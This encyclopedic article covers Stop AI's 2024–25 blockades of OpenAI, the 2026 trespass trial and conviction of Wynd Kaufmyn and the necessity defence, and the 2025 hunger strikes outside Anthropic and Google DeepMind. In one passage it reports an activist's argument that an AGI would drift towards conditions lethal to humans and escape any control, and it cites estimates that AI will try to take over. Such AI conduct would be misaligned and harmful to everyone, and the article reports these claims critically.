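# Stop AI's OpenAI blockades and the 2025 hunger strikes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

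## Stop AI and its argument for breaking the law

Stop AI is a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants a permanent international ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in every area. Between October 2024 and February 2025, its members repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Police arrested several of them, and in June 2026 a jury convicted one, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the group, refused food for 30 days outside the offices of Anthropic, a rival developer, and two men he had inspired fasted outside Google DeepMind in London.

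Other campaigners had stood outside AI companies with placards before, but Stop AI's members set out to get arrested and argued that this was justified.

### The break with PauseAI

Both of the group's main founders came out of PauseAI, a campaign that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in Utrecht in May 2023. Reichstadter met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI and moved to San Francisco in 2024. According to Morgan (2026), the two bonded over the idea of civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow. Kirchner already ran social media accounts under the name "No AGI", and in February 2024 he helped PauseAI US hold a lawful protest outside OpenAI.

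The collaboration ended when PauseAI US expelled Kirchner and Reichstadter. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, quotes the group's director, Holly Elmore, as saying, "I kicked them out." According to a November 2025 statement by PauseAI US, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum beneath WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, its leaders would not let the two men chain themselves to OpenAI's doors or block the way out, so they started Stop AI to allow such actions.

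PauseAI's code of conduct requires its protesters to obey all local, regional and national laws. At protests in the United States, a volunteer checks that nobody is obstructing the pavement. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told The Atlantic that his members stand in one place and perhaps deliver a message, without keeping anyone from work (reproduced in *Some key events described in the Atlantic article*). PauseAI and Stop AI also want different things, although both tend to describe their split as one over tactics. PauseAI asks for a temporary pause in training the most powerful systems (Transformer, *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*), while Stop AI wants the work to end permanently.

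Stop AI has never been large. In early 2025 The Register counted four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and persistent critic of the group, repeats those figures in her Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. Most of the core members once shared a house in West Oakland, according to the public broadcaster KQED. Kirchner had been an electrical engineering technician and neuroscience student before he left Seattle. Reichstadter, a jeweller with a degree in physics and mathematics, left two teenage children in Miami. He had a long record of similar protests, and in 2022 he spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. The group also counts Derek Allen as a co-founder.

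Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years, joined later. KQED says she taught computer science, while Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* says engineering. She met Kirchner and Reichstadter at a pro-Palestinian protest, started going to meetings and by early 2026 sat on the group's leadership council. Both main founders were gone by then. Reichstadter had left or lost his place during 2025, and the group expelled Kirchner that November after, by its account, he assaulted another member.

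### The demand

In a press release of 24 July, Stop AI (2025) called on governments to "permanently ban the development of AGI" and to shut down every project working towards it, including OpenAI. Two months earlier, Kirchner had named superintelligence as well, according to Campbell (2025), *SF protesters warn of 'human extinction' with AI's increasing intelligence*. By January 2026, the pinned post on Stop AI's Bluesky page asked for a global ban on superintelligence and left AGI out. Every version uses the word "permanent" or "permanently".

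An undated proposal by Stop AI, apparently from early 2025, goes much further. It calls for governments to destroy every general-purpose model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, beginning with any neural network whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A new federal agency would enforce the ban, and its staff would have to already believe that controlling AGI is impossible. Weiss-Blatt found a version, since deleted, that proposed life imprisonment for anyone who broke the 10²⁵ limit.

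The cap would later fall to 10¹² operations, which the group likens to Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. The comparison is mistaken because the cap limits total operations, while Watson's 80 teraflops was a speed, measured in operations per second. An ordinary laptop can perform 10¹² operations within seconds. Read literally, the rule would outlaw almost every neural network in use, which is hard to reconcile with the group's statement in the same document that it does not necessarily want to ban all AI.

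### What kind of lawbreaking this is

Civil disobedience means breaking the law openly and nonviolently for a political or moral end, while accepting the legal consequences. In its direct form, protesters break the law they think is wrong, as Rosa Parks did in 1955 when she kept her seat on a segregated bus. In its indirect form, they break a law they may not oppose in order to stop or publicise something else they think is wrong. Stop AI's blockades are indirect, because nobody in the group objects to the law of trespass.

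Members have described their actions as a way both to stop a wrong and to publicise it, which are different aims. On 22 February 2025 Reichstadter spoke of a right to take nonviolent action against "an imminent threat to our lives", then chained OpenAI's front doors shut. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, so the action could do very little to halt research, though it may have worked well as publicity.

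Members have also differed on the consequences of breaking the law. Kaufmyn took the traditional position before her trial, telling Gazetteer SF that she was willing to accept whatever followed (*A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, 2026). Kirchner argued in an October 2024 podcast that a criminal record does not matter to someone who will soon be dead.

### The argument and the objections to it

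Stop AI's case for obstruction is spread across press releases, speeches and interviews, and runs roughly as follows. Companies are building AI smarter than people, and nobody can prove that it will stay safe. The heads of those companies admit the danger. Little time is left and lawful means are too slow, so ordinary people may, or must, obstruct the companies' work.

Few dispute that companies are trying to build such systems. In the July 2025 release, which named Kirchner, Reichstadter and Allen as contacts, the group took its definitions from OpenAI, whose stated aim is AI "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI also says it wants AGI to benefit all of humanity. In its proposal, Stop AI answers that a cure for cancer is not worth having if it comes from a machine that might later want something fatal to us.

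The argument depends much more on the claim about proof. Kirchner told KQED in February 2025 that there is no way to show that something smarter than people "will stay safe forever", and that people have driven many less intelligent species to extinction. In the July release, the group put the burden of proof on developers. It argued that because extinction is irreversible, developers must demonstrate absolute safety, and that since they cannot, they must not build.

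Remmelt Ellen (2024), an organiser with the group, tried to supply the missing steps in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, which expanded on a press release that put the chance of extinction from AGI above 99 percent. He argued that experiments cannot settle the matter in advance because there is no AGI to experiment on, and that mathematics cannot either because nobody can soundly model how a self-modifying machine will affect the whole world around it. He added that complex systems do fail, and that the failures add up over a long enough period. He also claimed that an AGI's hardware and code would undergo a kind of natural selection, in which the parts that best secure their own upkeep and production would spread. Because those parts thrive in temperatures and chemical conditions that kill people, he argued, the system would drift towards conditions lethal to humans whatever goals its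 designers had given it, and no control mechanism could correct for all of this at once.

Few outside the group accepted the number. In a comment on the copy of *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* posted to the forum LessWrong, Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British group, said he respected the protest but wished Stop AI would drop the number, because even natural allies would have to disown it. Thomas Kwa was harsher, citing the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had read some of the underlying work and thought scientists in general would call it crankery.

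The objection seriously weakens the 99 percent figure but weakens the point about proof less. Ellen separated the two. His first few steps make a precautionary argument, in which he calls only for a guarantee that the long-run risk is below some tiny threshold. One can accept that argument without accepting his claims about natural selection among computer parts. It is still incomplete, because nobody can prove that any powerful technology will be safe forever, and being unable to prove safety does not show how large the danger is.

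Experts disagree widely on how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The October 2024 press release gave a range of 14 to 30 percent, which Ellen criticised in his own commentary for combining two different surveys, one of them with self-selected respondents. By July 2025 the group had dropped the 99 percent figure and was citing 19 percent, apparently from the same 2024 survey of AI researchers that had supplied the 14. The July release also credits Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whom members quote most, with estimating a 50 percent chance that AI will try to take over within five to twenty years, in interviews the group dates to October 2024. KQED reported in December 2025 that members often cite him for a 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". Trying to take over and wiping out humanity are different events, and neither figure is a measurement. Still, Stop AI's argument does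 not depend on the highest of these numbers, since even the lowest would give a reader who took it seriously reason to worry.

Kaufmyn relied most on statements by the companies' own leaders. Outside court in 2026, she cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in a January 2023 interview that the worst case is "lights out for all of us". By January 2026, the group's Bluesky page was linking to a report that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave 25 percent odds of AI going "really, really badly". Altman, Amodei and the head of DeepMind also signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

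Kirchner called this an admission that the product could kill everyone, and Reichstadter said in 2025 that Altman was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity." The second claim does not follow from the first. An executive can believe that a catastrophe is possible and that careful development makes it less likely. The 2023 statement calls for reducing the risk and gives no probability. One of the group's favourite quotations is Altman's remark that AI will probably end the world but produce great companies in the meantime, which Ellen himself described as Altman's "signature joke". The group replies that knowing the risk is enough, whatever OpenAI's leaders intend. It wrote in July 2025 that OpenAI is "knowingly risking everyone's lives". The quotations are good evidence that the danger is not a fringe invention, but they are weak evidence of how probable it is and no evidence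 of when it might happen.

The argument is most vulnerable on timing. In November 2025 Kaufmyn told reporters that she and her co-defendants saw "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", and asked what anyone else would do if they believed the same. The July release had claimed as evidence that o3, a model OpenAI revealed in December 2024, was "potentially AGI", based on one test. Ellen had already written in October 2024 that predicting AGI within a year made no sense to him, because a machine would need long practice in a world far messier than a game board. After Kirchner disappeared in November 2025, Ellen publicly asked people to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027.

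Stop AI does have an argument that holds even if a forecast fails. Its proposal says that nothing terrible will have happened if the group acts now and AGI takes five more years, but that there may be no second chance if people wait and AGI arrives in one. This is a reasonable argument for taking precautions early. It is a weaker argument that an emergency exists today, since anyone could have made it in 2011, when Shane Legg of DeepMind gave even odds of AGI by 2028, according to the group's own list of predictions. Ellen preferred to justify the blockades partly by harms already under way, such as deepfakes and disinformation. That avoids the forecasting problem, but those harms would not by themselves justify a permanent ban on AGI.

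Stop AI argues that lawful means are too slow. Reichstadter said in November 2025 that everyone who understood the threat had to take direct action "immediately", and the proposal calls the American government tyrannical for failing to protect people from AI. Ellen complained that Washington and OpenAI were ignoring the public. In a September 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 63 percent of respondents said regulators should actively prevent superintelligence. Ellen added, fairly, that answering a survey doesn't commit anyone to much.

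PauseAI draws the opposite lesson from public support. Elmore, whose group was demonstrating on Capitol Hill and meeting members of Congress in April 2026, called this "democratic change through democratic means". *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a conference that the British group helped to hold in the European Parliament that February. The Future of Life Institute has sought much of what Stop AI wants through a petition, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers, told Democracy Now! in August 2026 that most people he spoke to in Congress had not heard about the issue and were often very concerned when they did. The lawful route is therefore open, but it is slow. Whether it is too slow depends on the timeline, for which Stop AI's evidence is thin.

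Stop AI's historical examples also do not show that breaking the law is faster. Its proposal relies on a rule, drawn from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's research, that peaceful movements usually succeed once 3.5 percent of the population takes part. Chenoweth studied campaigns to bring down governments. In the United States, 3.5 percent is about 12 million people, who could all march legally. The group also credits roadblocks by Just Stop Oil, the British climate campaign, with ending new oil and gas licences, but gives no evidence to separate their effect from that of the 2024 change of government.

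Members have drawn conclusions of different strengths from these premises. Reichstadter claimed a right to block the doors, while Kirchner, in a press notice for 21 November 2025, spoke of a "legal and moral obligation" to stop OpenAI. Weiss-Blatt worries that such reasoning sets no limit on what protesters may do, since sitting in front of a company's door seems an oddly mild response if the company is about to kill everyone. The group answers that it will never turn violent and will condemn anyone who does, partly because it believes nonviolence works about twice as well. Valerie Sizemore, one of its leaders, told Goldman in April 2026 that organised nonviolent protest gives frightened people an alternative to violence. Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco District Attorney, rejected even the weaker claim of a right to block the doors, and took Kaufmyn's conviction as a message that protesters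 may not endanger public safety as a means to an end.

According to the proposal, a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. Ellen expected less. He wrote that a few people at OpenAI's gate could be a persistent nuisance to the company and draw attention to it, but that actually stopping AI would take many communities acting together to restrict its data, uses and hardware.

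## The OpenAI blockades and the necessity defence in court

### The first blockades

Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI began in September 2024. The group listed three actions in a notice for a January 2025 court date. On Thursday 12 September, protesters blocked the road outside OpenAI's building at 1515 Third Street, in the Mission Bay district. On Tuesday 24 September they blocked the entrance to another OpenAI office, at 575 Florida Street, and they returned there on Monday 21 October. The group's members tend to give a slightly later start date. Reichstadter, for example, told KQED that they had blocked OpenAI's doors "from October to February".

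The October action was the sit-in that Ellen had explained in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. The group planned to start at noon at the office's entrance gate. In its notice, Stop AI named only Kirchner and Reichstadter as defendants and did not give the number of arrests for any of the three days.

Stop AI announced that the two men would plead necessity, which excuses an offence committed to prevent a greater harm, because OpenAI was "building something that could kill everyone". They expected the court to postpone the trial by a few weeks, but the trial was still pending at the end of 2025. Both men returned to OpenAI's doors within seven weeks of the first court date.

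### 22 February 2025

Before the February protest, Stop AI said at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors, according to FOX LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Besides the usual demand for a ban, some protesters called for further investigation into the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. The county's medical examiner had ruled his death a suicide.

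Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group was about to lock the doors and "put our bodies on the line" to keep OpenAI from building AGI. Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity", ran a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked it. KQED reported that he, Kaufmyn and others then sat down in front of the door, and that the offices were closed for the weekend.

The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business after Chaining Doors* summarises the trial evidence about what happened next. OpenAI called 911 and asked for the protesters to be removed. Police officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could carry on protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. When they refused, the police cited them and cut the chain off the door.

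FOX LA, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reported three arrests, half the number of people who were supposed to risk arrest. Levy's later *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025) says three members chained themselves to the doors to stop employees from going to work, whereas KQED and the District Attorney both describe a chain on the door and people sitting in front of it. Another later account, *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) from the Israeli news site ynet, says police had told the protesters to let workers in, which is hard to reconcile with the office being closed. The 911 call shows that somebody acting for OpenAI knew about the protest, but it doesn't show that any employee was trying to enter.

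### The charges, the subpoena and the delays

The District Attorney charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours over the February protest:

- interfering with a business by obstruction (section 602.1(a) of California's Penal Code)
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business (section 602(k))
- unlawful assembly (section 407)
- refusing to disperse (section 409)

Prosecutors described the last of these charges as a refusal to disperse "at a riot", but they described no riot in their own account of the day. That section of the law also covers anyone who stays at an unlawful assembly after a lawful warning to leave. Reichstadter and Kirchner faced trespassing and other misdemeanour charges over protests going back to 2024.

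The three readily admitted to KQED that they had prevented OpenAI from doing business, and said they were going to court to raise awareness. That admission fits the weekday blockades of 2024 better than the Saturday protest in February. It also left the necessity defence as their main hope of acquittal.

Stop AI's lawyers wanted Altman to give evidence. On 3 November 2025 an investigator for the defence climbed on stage at a San Francisco theatre, where Altman was appearing with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, and served Altman with a subpoena. The group claimed responsibility online and promised that the trial would be the first in history in which a jury of "normal people" would be asked about the extinction threat from AI (Morgan, 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*).

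Altman's lawyers asked the court to quash the subpoena. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial, and the court quashed the subpoena in December. Kaufmyn still hoped to issue it again. She told Gazetteer SF that if the judge allowed a necessity defence, it would be "more than appropriate" for Altman to testify. The relevance of his testimony does depend on that defence. His views on the dangers of AI matter only if the jury has to decide whether Kaufmyn was preventing something worse, since they have no bearing on whether she sat on private property and refused to move.

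OpenAI had not commented when FOX LA reported on the February protest, and it did not respond to KQED in December. Gabriel Bronshteyn, a lawyer for Altman, declined to comment.

Contrary to the headline of Levy's report, the hearing on 21 November ended with the trial postponed to 5 December. Kirchner missed the November hearing, and Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. On 3 December Reichstadter announced on X that he would keep protesting at OpenAI. Police arrested him there the next day for allegedly breaching a judge's stay-away order, which barred him from the company's premises. The court then moved the trial to 29 January 2026, and on 5 December he was still in San Francisco County Jail without bond. By the time Morgan published her article in late February, he was free but still awaiting trial along with one other member.

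### What a necessity defence has to prove

California's standard jury instruction on necessity, CALCRIM No. 3403, puts the burden on the defendant. She has to show that each of the following is more likely than not:

1. She acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or somebody else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. What she did created no greater danger than the one she avoided.
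4. She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person in her position would have believed so too.
6. She had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

The defence fails if even one of these is missing. A judge can also keep the defence from the jury if the evidence for it is too weak.

Kaufmyn did not help build AI, so she did not contribute to the emergency. The comparison of dangers also favours her if a court accepts that extinction was the danger she was avoiding. A chained door can trap people inside a building, but the District Attorney described the incident without mentioning anyone inside.

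The emergency is much harder to establish. The necessity defence is meant for people in immediate danger, such as someone who breaks into a cabin to escape a blizzard, and Kaufmyn's horizon of one to three years is long by comparison. At a press conference before her trial, the AI researcher David Krueger described a more immediate threat, saying that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads" (Gazetteer SF). That comparison implies there is no time to call for help, but in their public statements about the February protest, the defendants did not identify any particular step that OpenAI was about to take that weekend.

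Reichstadter made a better argument by comparing the situation to being pushed towards a cliff when "no one knows how close that edge is" (KQED). A court could in principle treat the last chance to prevent an irreversible harm as the emergency. But, as with the group's warning that there may be no second chance, the defence would still need evidence that the last chance was close in February 2025.

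The most damaging fact for the defence on legal alternatives is that police had told the protesters how they could lawfully continue a few feet away. Kaufmyn could answer that a protest on the pavement would not have stopped OpenAI, so it was not an adequate alternative. That argument would have some merit for a blockade that was holding up research, but very little for a chain on a closed office.

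Kaufmyn could also have turned to lawful politics. After the verdict, she said the group was turning its attention from the companies to the city's legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies" (Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). She said this long after the blockade, so it does not prove what she believed in February 2025, but it strongly supports the argument that she had a legal alternative.

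The closed office also makes the two requirements about belief harder to meet. The instruction requires Kaufmyn to have believed that this act was necessary to prevent the harm, and a reasonable person would have to share that belief. Few people who have heard her speak would doubt that she fears extinction, but that fear alone does not meet the requirement. Kirchner's statement through the bullhorn about preventing OpenAI from building AGI supports her. Her own remark before the trial that she was "just focused on getting the message out" suggests that she was seeking publicity. One can argue that publicity was necessary because only an alarmed public would force governments to act, but then the chain prevents the harm only through a long series of decisions by other people.

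Kaufmyn's trial concerned only the Saturday action. The three actions in 2024 would have been a stronger test of the necessity defence because they all fell on working days, when a blocked entrance might at least have delayed somebody's work.

### An earlier case: United States v. Schoon

Protesters have tried this defence many times, and a federal appeals court considered it at length in *United States v. Schoon* (1991). In December 1989 about thirty people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest against American funding for El Salvador's government during its civil war. They chanted, splashed fake blood and obstructed the office's work, and some refused to leave when a federal officer ordered them to. The trial judge did not let the defendants argue necessity, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld their convictions.

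The appeals court went further than it needed to and held that necessity is never available for indirect civil disobedience, the kind that Stop AI practises. It gave three main reasons. A policy that Congress has lawfully adopted cannot count as a harm under the defence. Obstructing a tax office was unlikely to end the violence in El Salvador, since only a change of policy could do that. And people can always petition Congress, even if it is unlikely to listen.

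*Schoon* interprets federal law, so it does not bind a California court applying the state's own version of the defence. Its first reason also fits Stop AI badly, because Congress never voted for OpenAI to build AGI. The protesters also had a more direct target, since a large enough blockade of an AI company could interrupt the work they feared, while occupying a tax office in Arizona could not stop a war. However, the reasoning about legal alternatives applies almost unchanged, and Stop AI wants a permanent ban, which only governments can impose.

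### The trial and the verdict

Kaufmyn was the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, but the judge had not yet allowed it when the trial opened. Kaufmyn guessed the trial would last about ten days if he allowed the defence and less if not (Gazetteer SF).

The defence was able to call Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the best-known researchers to warn about advanced AI. His appearance suggests that Judge Michael Begert let the jury hear something about the dangers, since Russell had no evidence to give on whether Kaufmyn had blocked a door. Begert may still not have instructed the jury on necessity. A judge can hear the evidence and then decide that it is too weak to support the defence, and Begert might also have admitted the testimony to explain Kaufmyn's intentions.

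The public accounts do not make clear whether the jury was instructed on the necessity defence. ynet reported that the jury was not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law, which suggests that jurors considered the defence and rejected it, but the article does not mention an instruction. The prosecutor, Michael Foley, praised the jurors for staying focused on "the facts of the case and the governing law", which is consistent with either possibility.

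The accounts also omit what Russell was allowed to tell the jury. In Elon Musk's separate civil lawsuit against OpenAI, a federal judge ruled on 30 April 2026 that Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios (NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026)). That ruling did not apply to Kaufmyn's trial, where a necessity defence would have made extinction the central issue.

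The jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts, and the San Francisco District Attorney announced the verdict on 9 June 2026. Kaufmyn said Russell's testimony had led her to expect a different verdict, and that the result "made me disappointed in humans" (Gazetteer SF).

Jenkins praised the police for accommodating the protest fairly and framed the case as a matter of public safety. She had made a similar argument about pro-Palestinian protesters who blocked the Golden Gate Bridge, saying that free speech "cannot compromise public safety" (Davis Vanguard's *Golden Gate Protesters Face Felony Conspiracy Charges and Unprecedented Restitution Demand* (2025)). Civil rights advocates called that prosecution politically motivated and inconsistent with the city's tolerance for civil disobedience. Trapping motorists on a bridge poses a clearer safety risk than blocking a closed office, and Jenkins's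 office charged Kaufmyn only with misdemeanours.

According to Mishaan, Begert later dismissed the business-interference count "because of first amendment issues". Section 602.1 exempts people engaged in constitutionally protected activity, which may explain the ruling, but Mishaan's brief remark is the only public account of it. The blockade would still be unlawful, because the dismissal would leave three convictions, including the one for trespassing with intent to interfere with a business. In August, Democracy Now! still listed interference with a business among the offences for which she was in jail.

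### The sentence

Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail. She had faced up to a year and had expected about 30 days. Each day in custody counted as two, so she had seven to serve, starting on 14 August 2026. She also had to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan said she would challenge the stay-away order, which, as written, would keep Kaufmyn off the pavement where the police had invited her to protest.

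Several outlets, including IBTimes UK in *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026), described Kaufmyn as the first person believed to have been jailed for protesting against AI. Taken literally, this is wrong, because Reichstadter had been held in the same county's jail the previous December while awaiting trial. Kaufmyn was serving a sentence, so she may well be the first person *sentenced* to jail for such a protest, though the outlets reported their claim as a belief and gave no survey of other cases to support it.

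Speaking to Democracy Now! by telephone from jail, she repeated that AI might kill everyone, but also blamed it for surveillance, job losses, suicides and the killing of Palestinian families in Gaza. A necessity defence based on these present harms would have needed separate evidence that chaining OpenAI's door could prevent them.

The reports of her sentence mention the planned challenge to the stay-away order but no appeal against the convictions. The outcome of that challenge is not public. Reichstadter stood beside Kaufmyn on the steps of City Hall on the day her trial opened. The coverage records no verdict, plea or dismissal in his own case, either for the blockades or for his alleged return to OpenAI in December.

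## The hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In September 2025, six months after police cut his chain off OpenAI's door, Reichstadter turned to a legal form of protest, the hunger strike. He and the others who fasted that month consumed no calories. They drank water with electrolytes, and Reichstadter also took vitamins.

A fast obstructs nobody, so Anthropic's employees could walk past Reichstadter and get on with their work. Any pressure on them had to come from what he was doing to himself. Going without food for weeks is much harder than carrying a sign that warns of an emergency, so it is good evidence that the striker is sincere, though it is no evidence that the striker is right. The striker also names a person who could end the fast, and tries to make that person feel, or at least look, responsible for what happens next.

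Many of the best-known hunger strikers were prisoners. Ten Irish republicans died in a Northern Irish prison in 1981 after fasting for 46 to 73 days, and the British government was responsible for them because they were in its custody. A company has no comparable duty to someone fasting outside its office, so it can ignore the protester much more easily.

Kaufmyn risked a criminal record in the February 2025 blockade but little physical harm, whereas someone who fasts on a public pavement risks his health and faces little legal danger. A chained door affects everyone who wants to use it, whatever they think of the protesters, so a blockade can delay a day's research without persuading anyone inside. A hunger strike achieves nothing unless it moves someone. It can also be hard to end, because a person who vows to fast until the other side gives way must give up or die if it refuses.

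### Thirty days outside Anthropic

Reichstadter ate his last meal on 31 August. The San Francisco Standard reports in *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end* that on 1 September he set up a folding chair and a sign outside Anthropic's building on Howard Street and gave a security guard a letter for Dario Amodei. Morgan also dates his arrival to 1 September, but Zhou (2025) reports in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* that he delivered the letter on 2 September. Since 1 September was Labor Day, he may have begun his fast on the holiday and handed in the handwritten letter the next day.

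He counted the days in chalk on his sign and gave interviews on the pavement. Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week* describes him drinking from a bottle of water that a construction worker in the building had given him. Wilkins's *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike* reports that by day nine he had entered ketosis, in which the body burns fat for energy. He said he was "holding up okay".

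Wilkins thought Anthropic seemed an odd target at first glance, because Amodei had dismissed AGI as a "marketing term". Reichstadter chose the company because Amodei had admitted the danger, and told the Standard that it was building technology "that their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk". That makes sense for this kind of protest, since a moral appeal is stronger when its target has already conceded part of the case.

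He also appealed to Amodei's staff. During a video call with one of the London strikers, he retold the Bible story in which Abraham persuades God to spare Sodom if ten righteous people live there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who sat with him one Friday, told the Standard she might start her own fast.

Reichstadter had said he would continue his hunger strike until Amodei agreed to meet him, but he stopped after 30 days without a meeting. In the closing statement that Morgan quotes, he wrote that people with everything at stake "cannot stand by" while a "malignant conspiracy" against human safety flourished under the protection of corrupt and inept governments. The statement explains his intention to keep protesting more clearly than his decision to end the strike. He returned to OpenAI's doors two months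 later.

### The strikes in London and India

Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began fasting outside Google DeepMind's offices in Pancras Square a few days after Reichstadter started his fast. Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join Trazzi. Trazzi wrote online that he was monitoring his health and that medics at nearby King's Cross were willing to help in an emergency.

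He fasted for seven days. The Standard reports that he had a fainting episode and stopped on the advice of two doctors, while other accounts say he nearly fainted. Sheremet continued alone and ended his fast after 16 days. He had announced at the start that he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted. Another person fasted in India and livestreamed it.

### Whether this was Stop AI's escalation

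The fasts came after the blockades but were mostly not an escalation by Stop AI. According to Morgan, Reichstadter left the group in August 2025 amid internal disputes, so he was no longer a member when he began his fast outside Anthropic. He had also used the method before he was involved with the group, fasting for two weeks in April 2022 outside the offices of Daniella Levine Cava, the mayor of Miami-Dade County, to demand that she declare a climate emergency.

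The London strikers did not come from Stop AI's campaign either. Trazzi and Sheremet named Reichstadter in their opening statements but did not mention Stop AI. Trazzi wrote during his fast that he probably would not have been there without Reichstadter's example, but Reichstadter told Wilkins that they had not coordinated the protests beforehand.

The fast still had some links to Stop AI and its blockades. Wilkins's article carries a picture credited partly to Stop AI, which suggests that the group helped to publicise the fast, and Reichstadter still had charges pending from the blockades. He also still supported blockades, and on day nine he urged people to go and lock the companies' doors. The fast put him at greater physical risk than the blockades had, but at less legal risk.

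### What Reichstadter asked for

Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop developing advanced AI, whatever its rivals did, and to do everything in its power to end the global race. He told Zhou that if Amodei refused, Amodei should meet him "face-to-face as a human being" and explain why he felt entitled to put society in danger. Wilkins quotes a shorter version: "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation."

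Stopping was a much larger request than a meeting, because it would have meant giving up the business of a company that had just raised about $13 billion. A meeting would have taken perhaps an hour of Amodei's time and slowed no research, and by Reichstadter's account it would have ended the fast. Refusing could make Amodei look callous, but he may have worried that agreeing would encourage others to fast for a meeting.

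Reichstadter did not think one company's halt would be enough. He told Zhou that the world's superpowers needed to agree to prohibit advanced AI, and he wanted Anthropic to use its resources to help bring about such an agreement. But his demand that Anthropic halt did not depend on that agreement. The Standard makes his demand sound conditional when it says that Trazzi, "like Reichstadter", was asking for a halt if other companies also paused.

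### The conditional pause commitment

Trazzi's main request was much narrower. He asked Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, to state publicly that DeepMind would halt development of frontier AI models, the most advanced ones, if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Sheremet asked for this too. Both also called on DeepMind's staff to do everything they could to stop the race, but the public commitment was the only specific act they asked of Hassabis.

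A company gives up very little on the day it makes such a promise, because work continues until everyone else agrees. The promise also addresses the usual objection to stopping. Suppose a company would most like everyone to pause, would tolerate everyone racing, and most fears being the only one to stop. Unlike an unconditional halt, a conditional promise doesn't expose it to that outcome, provided that the others keep their word. Refusing to make the promise would therefore suggest that the company wanted to keep going even if everyone else stopped, or that it did not trust the others to comply.

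Trazzi hoped that one promise would lead to more. He said in Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) that if enough company leaders made it publicly, the result would be "global coordination around a pause".

That step is doubtful. If every company promises to stop once the others have stopped, none has to go first, and all of them can carry on forever without breaking their word. Trazzi's written request partly avoids this problem, since it requires the others only to *agree* to halt, and a full set of public promises might count as an agreement. He described a weaker request to Business Insider, asking Hassabis to say he would not *release* any more frontier models if the other labs also stopped releasing them. A company could keep that promise while training ever more powerful models for its own use.

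Even the written version leaves several things open:

- **Who counts.** The request covers "all the other major AI companies" but does not list them. A short list leaves out developers who could catch up during the pause, and a long one gives more companies the power to prevent it by refusing.
- **Verification.** The public can see when a company releases a model, but a training run inside a private data centre is much easier to hide. Once its rivals have paused, a company may gain a great deal by cheating. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its headline from the standard model of this problem, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating.
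- **Duration.** Trazzi did not say when or on what conditions work could resume. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed one answer, which an article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, discusses at length. Developers would test models for dangerous capabilities. If one failed, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until the danger had been brought below agreed thresholds.
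- **Competition law.** The Lawfare article explains that a company which pauses on its own under public pressure runs little antitrust risk, because the key element of such a case is an agreement between competitors. But an agreement between competitors is exactly what Trazzi's condition requires.

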